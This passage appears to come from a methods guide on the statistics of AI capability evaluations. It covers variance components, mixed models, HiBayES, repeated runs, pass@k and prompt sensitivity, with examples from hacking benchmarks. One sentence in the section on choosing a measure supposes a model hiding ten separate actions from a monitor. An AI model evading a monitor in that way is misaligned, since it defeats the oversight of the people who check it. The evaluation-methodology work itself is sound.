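To keep the arithmetic short, the example sets the three-way interaction between task, prompt and scaffold to zero. A real pilot with repeated runs could estimate it.

The variance components must add up to 0.210, because the mean score of pass-or-fail results determines their total variance. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a mean score of 0.3 is 0.7 below a pass and 0.3 above a failure. The average squared distance from the mean is then 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. The run component is the average of P(1 − P) over all cells, where P is the probability of success in a cell. The other components add up to 0.124, which is the variance of P.

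With only one prompt, the pilot's estimates would average 0.096 for the task component and 0.007 for the scaffold component, because each estimate would include that component's interaction with the prompt.

### Negative estimates and missing cells

An estimated variance component can be negative because it is calculated by subtraction, even though a true variance can't be. If the mean square for scaffolds had been 0.150 instead of 1.386, the estimated component would have been (0.150 − 0.186)/200, or about −0.0002. Negative estimates are common when a facet has few levels. If scaffolds made no difference, about 63% of pilots of this size would give one. Even if the true component were 0.006, about one pilot in eight would, assuming normally distributed effects. Evaluators usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but that zero doesn't show that the facet doesn't matter.

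Missing cells can make a scaffold look better than it is. Suppose the 30 easier tasks have an average success rate of 40%, the ten hardest have 0%, and the third scaffold crashes on those ten. Its average over the tasks it completed is 40%, while an equally good scaffold that completed all 40 would average 30%. The formulas in the table also no longer apply, because they assume that every task was run with every scaffold the same number of times.

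The usual remedy is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. It finds the component values that make the observed results most probable, while accounting for the fact that the overall average was estimated from the same data. When cells are missing, it still uses results from the other scaffolds to estimate each task's difficulty, so skipping the hard tasks doesn't inflate the third scaffold's estimated performance. When the pilot is complete and no estimates are negative, REML gives the same answers as the mean squares. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) notes this agreement for a design in which models from seven providers scored the same set of calls. In that study, differences between the calls accounted for only 34.4% of the variation in a score, on average.

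REML can't correct for missing runs if a scaffold tends to crash when the model is about to fail. The missing runs are then mostly failures, so the remaining results make the scaffold look better than it is. REML also sets negative variance estimates to zero. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on measuring the body's responses in psychology, warns that researchers then get no standard error or interval for those estimates. An evaluator therefore can't tell how uncertain a zero is.

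### Scores near 0 or 1

Because the average score fixes the total variance, it is risky to carry variance components from one set of tasks to another. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that model E in the joint hacking exercise averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench under the original prompt. The total variance is about 0.22 on Intercode and 0.09 on Cybench, so components from an Intercode pilot would be too large for Cybench even if prompts and scaffolds worked the same way on both.

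Success rates near 0 or 1 also provide less information about ability. In the simplest statistical model of test answers, according to a chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, a task with success probability P adds P(1 − P) to the precision of an ability estimate. A task the AI model solves half the time adds 0.25, while one it solves 2% of the time adds about 0.02. According to the same chapter, a benchmark can have high overall reliability but provide almost no information about the strongest models, because they pass nearly everything. A new, difficult hacking benchmark provides little information about most models because they fail nearly everything.

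A logistic mixed model handles such results better, because it describes effects on the log-odds of success instead of on the success rate. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For task t and scaffold s, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P_{ts}}{1-P_{ts}} = \mu + \nu_t + \nu_s + \nu_{ts}$$

Log-odds can take any value, so no combination of effects can push a probability below 0 or above 1. "Mixed" means the equation contains both a fixed average, μ, and random effects such as those of tasks and scaffolds. The equation has no term for runs because P already determines the variance between runs, which is P(1 − P).

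Evaluators can't add a log-odds component to those in the full example, or compare it with them, because it is on a different scale. For example, a scaffold component of 0.25 on the log-odds scale corresponds to a typical effect of 0.5, which raises a 50% success rate to 62% but a 2% success rate only to about 3%. The scaffold therefore interacts with the task on the percentage scale but not on the log-odds scale, where both tasks change by the same amount.

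Analyses that need a variance for chance on the log-odds scale conventionally use π²/3 (about 3.29), the variance of the standard logistic distribution, as Hardy and colleagues did in their Bayesian analysis of agent leaderboards. That figure does not correspond to the 0.086 in the example. If the threshold is a percentage of tasks solved, the evaluator should draw many tasks and scaffolds from the fitted distributions, convert each log-odds to a probability, and calculate the components from those probabilities.

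### NIST on fixed and similar questions

Logistic mixed models are a type of generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In AI 800-3 (2026), NIST proposes using GLMMs to estimate generalized accuracy. Unlike benchmark accuracy, generalized accuracy also covers similar questions outside the benchmark.

In the hand-calculated pilot, the score with any one scaffold is an average over 40 tasks with five runs each. When the score is used to estimate benchmark accuracy, its only error comes from chance differences between runs. The variance of that error is 0.086/200, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. To estimate generalized accuracy with the same scaffold, the evaluator must add (0.090 + 0.020)/40 to the variance to account for the choice of tasks, which raises the standard error to nearly 6 points. A claim about dangerous capability should usually use the larger standard error,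 because an attacker won't be limited to the evaluator's 40 tasks.

NIST compared 22 language models on general benchmarks, a proxy for dangerous capabilities, and calculated the margin of error in three ways. The common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this method gave intervals that were much too wide, because it counted differences in difficulty between questions as error even though the questions were fixed. For generalized accuracy, the method gave valid intervals, but running each question several times narrowed them, and a generalized linear mixed model narrowed them further.

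The GLMM's interval is narrower because it assumes more about the data, such as how question difficulty is distributed, so the interval is justified only if those assumptions are roughly right. NIST found that the GLMM and the simpler methods gave similar estimates when the assumptions held. A GLMM also gives evaluators some ways to check its assumptions, and its estimates for individual questions can expose flaws in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

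NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, gives an example with two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a general reasoning benchmark. The language models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, results varied more between questions and less between repeated answers to the same question. On the fallacy task, the opposite was true. This is expected because both tasks have the same mean score and therefore the same total variance, about 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, so a task with less variation between runs must have more from other sources. An evaluator would gain more from extra questions on the penguin task and from extra runs on the fallacy task.

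NIST's decomposition separates variation between questions from variation within them. For a hacking evaluation, the evaluator would have to add prompt and scaffold as random effects. With only three scaffolds, estimating the scaffold variance would then be as difficult with a GLMM as it is by hand.

### Bayesian fitting and the choice of prior

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of a variance component are plausible before the pilot. Updating the prior with the pilot results gives the posterior, the same kind of distribution for after the pilot. A sensible prior excludes negative variances, and the posterior provides an interval even when the most likely value is close to zero. Bayesian methods can also handle sparse data through partial pooling, which moves the estimate for a rarely tested scaffold towards the average of the others.

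When a factor has few levels, though, the prior can determine the estimate. The table illustrates this with the scaffold data from the hand calculation. It shows the posterior mean of the scaffold component under three priors for its square root, the typical size of a scaffold's effect. The posterior calculation treats the interaction's mean square as known.

| Prior for the typical scaffold effect | Posterior mean of the component |
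|---|---|
| Half-normal with a scale of 5 points, which favours small effects | 0.005 |
| Any value from 0 to 25 points equally likely | 0.018 |
| Any value from 0 to 50 points equally likely | 0.040 |

The largest estimate is eight times the smallest, although all of them come from the same 600 runs. *Logistic random effects regression models*, a comparison of statistical packages, found a similar problem in small data sets where the true variance component was close to zero. Some packages estimated the variance as exactly zero, and the Bayesian estimates depended heavily on the prior. In one program, the priors ranged from uniform between 0 and 1 to uniform between 0 and a million. An evaluator with three scaffolds should therefore publish the prior and repeat the analysis with at least one other prior that allows larger effects. If the threshold decision changes, the pilot data are not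 enough to settle it.

### HiBayES

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute propose Bayesian GLMMs as a general method for AI evaluations. Their argument is partly about cost, since a single agent task can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens and evaluators may have fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Their statistical models follow the structure of the data, for example with runs grouped by question and questions grouped by subject area. They fit several versions and use WAIC, an information criterion, to estimate which would best predict new results.

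The HiBayES demonstrations all use general benchmarks. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The 95% intervals for its accuracy were 44–49% on coding and 83–85% on reasoning. A simple average over all the answers would be about 78%, mainly because there were far more reasoning questions, whereas HiBayES estimated overall performance as midway between the two areas. Which estimate is better depends on whether the claim gives both areas equal weight.

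Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional standard errors are too narrow, but they compare them with 95% intervals, which extend about two standard errors on each side. An ordinary 95% interval calculated from the same counts is 44–50% for coding and 83–85% for reasoning. These are almost exactly the HiBayES intervals, because each area had thousands of answers. In the second demonstration, which compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o, HiBayES and conventional t-tests showed the same differences on two of the four benchmarks.

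The first demonstration's prior was too confident, but it did no harm. Under that prior, the typical difference between a subject area and the overall average was almost certainly below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about five points near a 50% success rate. The two areas were 37 points apart, and the data overrode the prior. Three scaffolds would provide too little data to do the same. The eight-point scaffold effect in the invented example is at least 0.3 on the log-odds scale, so an evaluator who copied this prior would have nearly ruled out that effect before starting.

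The third demonstration is closer to a hacking evaluation. Four language models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, producing 11,650 results. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly, because it implies that tasks with the same predicted success rate will have similar results. Luettgau and colleagues got a better fit with a beta-binomial model, which lets the actual probability vary around the prediction. The invented example has a similar pattern, since a beta distribution with its mean of 0.30 and its between-cell variance of 0.124 is U-shaped, with most cells near 0 or 1.

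More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. A single average effect of reasoning would have hidden this interaction. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared four methods on agent data. Its Bayesian estimates of the reasoning effect were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. That stability is useful in a small pilot, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when they are wrong.

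One of the paper's recommendations is dangerous for safety decisions. Luettgau and colleagues say that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose a well-tested older model has an interval of 25–30%, and a new one, tested on only a few tasks, has an interval of 5–60%. Under their rule, the two would count as equivalent, although the new model might be twice as capable. Testing the new model less would make that conclusion easier to reach. To show equivalence, an evaluator would need to decide how large a difference matters and then show that the difference between the models is almost certainly smaller.

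### HiBayES on hacking challenges

The joint exercise on Cybench and Intercode applied HiBayES to a dangerous capability. The best-fitting version was a beta-binomial model with tasks nested within benchmarks and partial pooling across the two AI models. Seah and colleagues also added a level for domains above the benchmarks, but that version fitted slightly worse.

For the effects of settings such as prompt and temperature, they used a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. For interactions they halved the standard deviation to 0.5, because that helped the fitting procedure converge. If these effects are on the usual log-odds scale, the narrower prior puts 95% of its weight on changes no larger than a shift from 50% to 73%. It allows sizeable interactions but pulls estimates from sparse data towards zero, so when a setting appears to affect all AI models alike, the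 prior may be part of the reason.

The analysis estimated the effects of particular settings, such as removing the Python tool. This suits fixed facets, but it doesn't provide the variance components for prompts and scaffolds that a design projection needs. Two benchmarks, two AI models and three prompts would have been too few to estimate those components well anyway.

### Software

The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* package for Python reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. In R, lme4 fits logistic mixed models, and brms fits Bayesian ones. *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* used brms on recordings of brain activity. It also explains how to run a design projection on draws from the posterior, so that the projected precision reflects uncertainty in the components.

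The R package aiEvalR does both the pilot analysis and the projection. The worked example in aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core* crosses 20 tasks with three prompts, two AI models and two runs. It treats the task as the object of measurement and the AI model as a source of error, which is the reverse of what a capability evaluation needs. An evaluator who copied the example without swapping these roles would get a coefficient for how reliably the test ranks tasks by difficulty.

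## How much scores vary between repeated runs

In the invented pilot, chance variation between runs accounted for 41% of the total variance (0.086 of 0.210). Evaluators can measure this component more easily than the others because they only have to rerun the same test.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) distinguish this randomness from variation that comes from outside the model, such as when a live web page changes or a tool times out. These outside changes can still make runs differ even if fixing the random seed makes the token choices repeat.

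Small differences grow over a long task, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same model on the same software task. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

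Both runs had a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token. The text can still vary because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and sometimes which token is most probable. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies varying batch size as the main reason that nearly all model servers give varying answers at temperature zero. The company's researchers asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the order of additions independent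 of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. An evaluator who reaches a model through its developer's servers usually can't make that change.

### What averaging over runs removes

If a model solves a task with probability p, its pass/fail score on that task has a variance of p(1 − p) between runs. Averaging R independent runs divides that variance by R.

Only the run component shrinks in this way. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example uses 40 tasks, one prompt and one scaffold, and wants a conclusion that covers other tasks, prompts and scaffolds. The variance of the error is then

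$$\frac{0.090 + 0.006 + 0.020}{40} + 0.001 + 0.006 + 0.001 + \frac{0.086}{40R}$$

With one run per task, the standard error is 11.4 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce it to 10.6, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 10.4. If an evaluator can do 80 runs instead of 40, how she divides them between new tasks and repeats matters a good deal.

| Use of 80 runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
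| 40 tasks, one scaffold, two runs each | 10.9 points |
| 80 tasks, one scaffold, one run each | 10.3 points |
| 40 tasks, two scaffolds, one run each | 9.1 points |

If the only scaffold lacks a debugger, the model will lack one in every run, however many runs there are.

### Repeated hacking attempts

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. The server had a web shop open to a database attack, a login with a guessable password, and a file store that anyone could enter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three weaknesses in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25. These are old or small models and the targets were easy, but the results show how little a single run can reveal. An evaluator who ran GPT-4o-mini once would have been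 almost as likely to record a failure as a success.

Claude's 39 failures all happened because Anthropic's servers were overloaded and cut the runs short. Claude exploited all three weak points in every other run. An earlier draft of the paper had classified the overload errors as safety refusals. An attacker would try again later, so an evaluator should rerun such cases instead of counting them as failures. The overload also affected many runs in the same seven-hour batch, so the failures weren't independent, and the usual formulas would understate the uncertainty.

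Harder tests often have fewer runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one of the institute's two simulated company networks in six of ten attempts. It completed the attack on the other network, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. If its true success rate on the second network was 30%, a test with one attempt would have missed the capability 70% of the time, and a test with three attempts would have missed it 34% of the time.

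AISI had previously reported that an earlier version of the model completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. The rise from three to six may be due to chance, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is 7% to 65%.

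Newer models seem to be more consistent on the tasks they can solve at all. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag challenges, with five runs per model on each challenge. They counted a challenge as within a model's reach if at least two runs succeeded, to guard against lucky successes. Newer models succeeded in a larger share of runs on the challenges within their reach, especially the harder ones. But this rule would usually exclude challenges that a model solves only rarely. A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five runs.

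Partial credit makes results vary less, because a score between 0 and 1 with an average of p reaches its maximum variance, p(1 − p), only if every result is 0 or 1. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) tested ten agents on ten capture-the-flag challenges and awarded credit for each checkpoint reached. Pilot runs generally varied little, so three runs of each challenge seemed enough. The evaluator still has to decide whether completing half of an attack is half as dangerous as completing all of it.

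### The 60,000-run study

The most detailed measurements of variation between runs come from ordinary programming, a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three openly released models with two scaffolds, both at temperature zero and at each model's recommended temperature. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, in which a model must fix reported problems in real software. This produced 60,000 runs.

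Most published scores come from one run per task. Here, the highest and lowest of a configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If a developer ran an old and a new agent once each and the new one scored two or three points higher, the difference might be due entirely to chance.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. The standard deviation stayed the same for two of the six pairs of model and scaffold and rose for the other four, though with ten runs each the rises may be chance. The setting also lowered one model's average score with one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who chose zero to make results repeatable would have gained no repeatability and missed a third of the successes. (In the joint hacking exercise, by contrast, one model did better at lower temperatures.)

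For the strongest model, Devstral-2, the choice of scaffold changed the score far more than random variation between runs did. At its recommended temperature, the model averaged 63.5% with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Repeating runs with only one scaffold would not have revealed this gap.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs of the whole benchmark each of two agents needs before a real difference between them is likely to show. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference is Δ, the number is

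$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. With the largest σ, 1.8 points, detecting a one-point difference takes 51 runs per agent.

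Those figures depend on having 500 tasks. In the 40-task hacking example, σ is √(0.086/40), or 4.6 points, so detecting even a five-point difference would take 14 runs per model. When an evaluator compares one model with a fixed threshold, the formula no longer needs the 2 at the front, because the threshold doesn't vary. Both calculations cover only performance on the same tasks with the same scaffold.

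### Newer models and other benchmarks

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 programming tasks in October 2026. Chance variation between runs gave a margin of error of 0.4 to 1.9 points. The choice of tasks gave a margin of 3.3 to 5.5 points, so adding tasks would have improved precision more than adding runs.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the smallest run-to-run margin, 0.4 points, although its results varied more within each task than any other model's. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute the small margin to variation averaging out across tasks. But that much variation within tasks implies a margin of about 1.5 points, so the five overall scores probably fell close together by chance. Measuring the variance within each task and averaging it across tasks, as in the pilot, gives a steadier estimate because it uses 100 sets of five results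 instead of one.

With few tasks, chance can move the overall score by many points. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) evaluated one unchanged agent ten times on the same 20 games, and its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4. With a threshold of 50, the same agent would have scored below the threshold in some runs and above it in others.

The variation often comes from a limited set of tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model passed 15 of 32 programming scenarios in all five runs, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs. Variance between runs was therefore 22% of the total, about half its share in the invented pilot.

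The share of variance that comes from repeated runs can depend on what the evaluator scores, even when the outputs are the same. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle. Repeated answers to the same prompt accounted for 10.6% of the variance in originality but 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas. This creative task is a distant proxy for hacking, but the result is a reason to estimate run variance separately for each scoring rule.

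### At least one success in k attempts

Attackers can use run variance to their advantage by trying again. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If the evaluator makes R runs of each of N tasks and task i succeeds cᵢ times, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{R-c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{R}{k}\right]$$

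The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only failures. The estimate is unbiased (right on average) because each set is a fair sample of k attempts. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − cᵢ/R)ᵏ, is too low on average. With three successes in ten runs, it gives a pass@5 of 0.83, while the unbiased estimate is 0.92. The unbiased formula needs at least k runs, so estimating pass@100 from ten runs per task requires further assumptions about how success rates vary between tasks.

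An average score doesn't determine pass@k. Suppose a model's average success rate is 0.3. If all tasks are equally hard, pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 0.97. If the model solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 and can never solve the others, pass@10 is 0.50. The invented pilot is closer to the second case. If its success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, pass@10 is about 0.56, so a model that scores 30% on single attempts would cross a 50% threshold for an attacker with ten tries.

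The increase from pass@1 to pass@2 equals the variance between runs, averaged over tasks. If p is the probability that a single run solves a task, the increase for that task is 1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p), which is the variance of a pass/fail result. Readers can therefore calculate the average run variance from any report that gives both scores.

A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found an average score of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two models. In the tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs and GPT-6 Astra solved 36, but Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs and Opus solved nine.

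### Which measure fits the threat

An evaluator should use pass@k if a failed attempt does the attacker little harm and success is easy to recognise. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can run the model a hundred times overnight without alerting anyone, and will know at once if an exploit works.

Someone with ten different sets of instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks of laboratory work to find out whether any of them is right, so the average success rate better describes how useful one answer is to them. The average also suits an attack on a closely watched network, where the first failure may alert the defenders. If a single failure ruins the plan, the evaluator should use pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For example, a model may have to hide ten separate actions from a monitor. If it succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are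 independent, it would get through all ten only 35% of the time.

Extra attempts also cost money, so a fair comparison holds total spending fixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same number of tokens in total. Ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse with ten attempts. They didn't make this comparison for hacking.

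*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes merging the distinct vulnerabilities found in repeated runs and scoring them as one campaign, to represent an attacker who wants as many ways in as possible. More runs may add few new vulnerabilities, though. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave agents two attempts at finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps, and when both attempts succeeded, they exploited exactly the same one in 42 of 44 cases.

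### When every run fails

If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all n runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. After ten failures, the limit is 26%, though the approximation gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n. The limit falls to 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300.

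Even a 1% success rate may be too high, because an attacker who made 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker has less than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator needs about 4.3 times as many runs as the attacker would make attempts, with no successes.

Pooling runs over tasks can make a result look stronger than it is. Suppose a model fails all five runs on each of 40 hacking tasks. The 200 failures suggest its average success rate on those tasks is at most about 1.5%. But each task had only five runs, so the model might still solve any one of them up to 45% of the time. And because the evaluator sampled only 40 tasks, the model could solve up to 7% of similar tasks every time. More runs on the same 40 tasks wouldn't lower the 7% figure.

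In Erdem's data, Gemini opened the file of stolen passwords in only two of its 100 runs, and a ten-run test would have missed this behaviour 82% of the time. Gemini never tried the file's passwords on the server's login, which puts the upper limit on the rate of that behaviour at 3%. This limit applies only to Erdem's scaffold, which let Gemini see little more than its last five exchanges. With its full history available, qwen reused passwords in 57 runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 49 with the same short memory as Gemini, so memory isn't the whole explanation. Even after 100 failures, though, Gemini might reuse passwords if it could remember more.

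## How much scores vary with prompt wording and demonstrations

Repeating a run with the same prompt doesn't show how the model would have done with a different one. In studies that vary the prompt, scores change by anywhere from almost nothing to 76 percentage points. Nearly all of these studies used general benchmarks, which are only a proxy for dangerous capabilities.

Studies disagree about how much prompts matter partly because "prompt" can cover different kinds of changes. In the plastic-bottle test by Haase and colleagues, the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Their ten prompts ranged from a version with spelling mistakes to one that gave the model a creative persona, so we can't tell from the 36% how much rewording alone would have mattered.

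### Four kinds of prompt change

Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" for at least four kinds of change, which an evaluator needs to handle differently.

| Change | Example in a hacking test | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout | "Find the flag" becomes "Recover the flag" | Random, if any of the versions would have done |
| Strategy instruction | "Plan the attack before you run a command" | Fixed |
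| Answer format | "Reply with the flag and nothing else" | Fixed, with scoring that recognises other correct forms |
| Demonstrations | A worked solution to another challenge | Number fixed; choice and order random within a stated pool |

Only changes of wording and layout meet Messing's rule for interchangeable prompts. An instruction about strategy, such as telling the model to plan its attack, changes what the score measures, because a model that plans only when told to is less useful to a novice than one that plans unasked. The evaluator should therefore decide which instructions the specified attacker would think of and report the result for each one separately.

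### Wording effects in early and current models

The 76-point figure comes from Sclar and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Sclar's team changed small details of the template around each question and recorded the gap in scores between the best and worst templates for several openly released models. Templates that helped one model often did little for another. Mizrahi and colleagues then found that model rankings under different templates agreed only weakly or moderately, so which of two models scored higher could depend on the template.

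*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models still have this problem by altering questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points three of the tested models lost to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
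|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Blank lines, spaces or quotation marks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typos still lowered the commercial models' scores by many points. That matters little for a misuse evaluation, since both the evaluator and an attacker can proofread their prompts. Paraphrasing is closer to the choice an evaluator faces, and it lowered Claude's score by less than half a point and GPT-5's by almost six. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

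Romanou and colleagues also report that prompt changes account for more than 25% of the variance in the commercial models' results and about half for most of the open ones. They call these shares upper bounds because they ran each version of a question only once, so the shares include chance variation between runs. The true share can be much smaller. In the invented hacking pilot with one scaffold, prompt wording and its interaction with tasks make up 0.008 of a total variance of 0.204, or 4%. With only one run per prompt, the 0.086 due to chance would be counted as well, and the share would appear to be 46%. The inflation is probably smaller in *Brittlebench*, because a multiple-choice answer leaves less room for chance than a long attack, but measuring the difference would require repeated runs.

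### Why the estimates disagree

Many of the largest effects of prompt wording come from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. Older evaluation software often ignores the text a model writes and compares the probabilities it gives to the answer options. With this method, the small model Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the template. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones instead, the standard deviation between templates fell from 28 points to 0.5, and the average correlation between rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the conventional software already recognised equivalent answers, rankings were equally stable with both methods.

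Results on individual questions can change even when the average is stable. Human markers checked Gemma's answers to 50 questions from each of three benchmarks. On school science, 86% of the questions had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates, compared with only 52% on GPQA Diamond, which is much harder. This interaction between task and prompt averages out better over hundreds of questions than over 40 hacking tasks.

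A judge model also needs a prompt, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how sensitive the judge is to that prompt's wording instead of assuming it isn't. In a very small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), one judge picked the same answer under two equivalent prompts on eight of ten questions, and another did so on seven. However, those judges had to choose the better of two answers, which is harder than checking one answer against a key.

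Agents can lose credit in a similar way. According to *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), one scaffold often ended customer-service conversations in a way that didn't trigger scoring, so a public leaderboard graded only about half of the scaffold's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. A hacking agent could also find the flag but never submit it in the required form. Evaluators should therefore search the transcript for the flag before counting an attempt as a failure.

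Studies of the same current model also disagree, so scoring doesn't explain everything. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three different prompts. One asked for the answer, one assigned an expert persona and prescribed a method, and one required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Ku's tests showed that GPT-5's scores were equivalent to within two points, as were Claude Opus 4's. In *Brittlebench*, however, paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by almost six points.

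One reason may be that GPT-5 scored close to 100% on Ku's questions. If all questions were equally hard, a prompt that lowered the log-odds of success by 0.5 would reduce a score of 50% to 38%, but a score of 98.8% only to 98.0%, which is well within Ku's margin. But two small models scored about 57% and 63%, and their scores also differed by no more than 1.5 points between prompts. Ku couldn't establish equivalence for these models, so a moderate effect remains possible.

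GPT-5 also reasoned before answering in Ku's test but hardly at all in *Brittlebench*. Reasoning seems to have made strategy instructions less useful. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), an instruction to break questions into parts improved a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 26.8% on one benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 gained almost nothing or did slightly worse. But reasoning did little to protect Claude Opus 4.5 against bad wording. When Romanou and colleagues had it reason step by step, its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

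The same data can look alarming or unremarkable depending on the statistic used. Sclar's measure, the gap between the best and worst prompts, grows with the number of prompts and includes chance variation. Suppose wording had no effect in the invented pilot, and the evaluator ran the 40 tasks once with each of 100 prompts. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The highest and lowest of 100 normally distributed scores are about five standard deviations apart on average, so she would see a gap of about 23 points.

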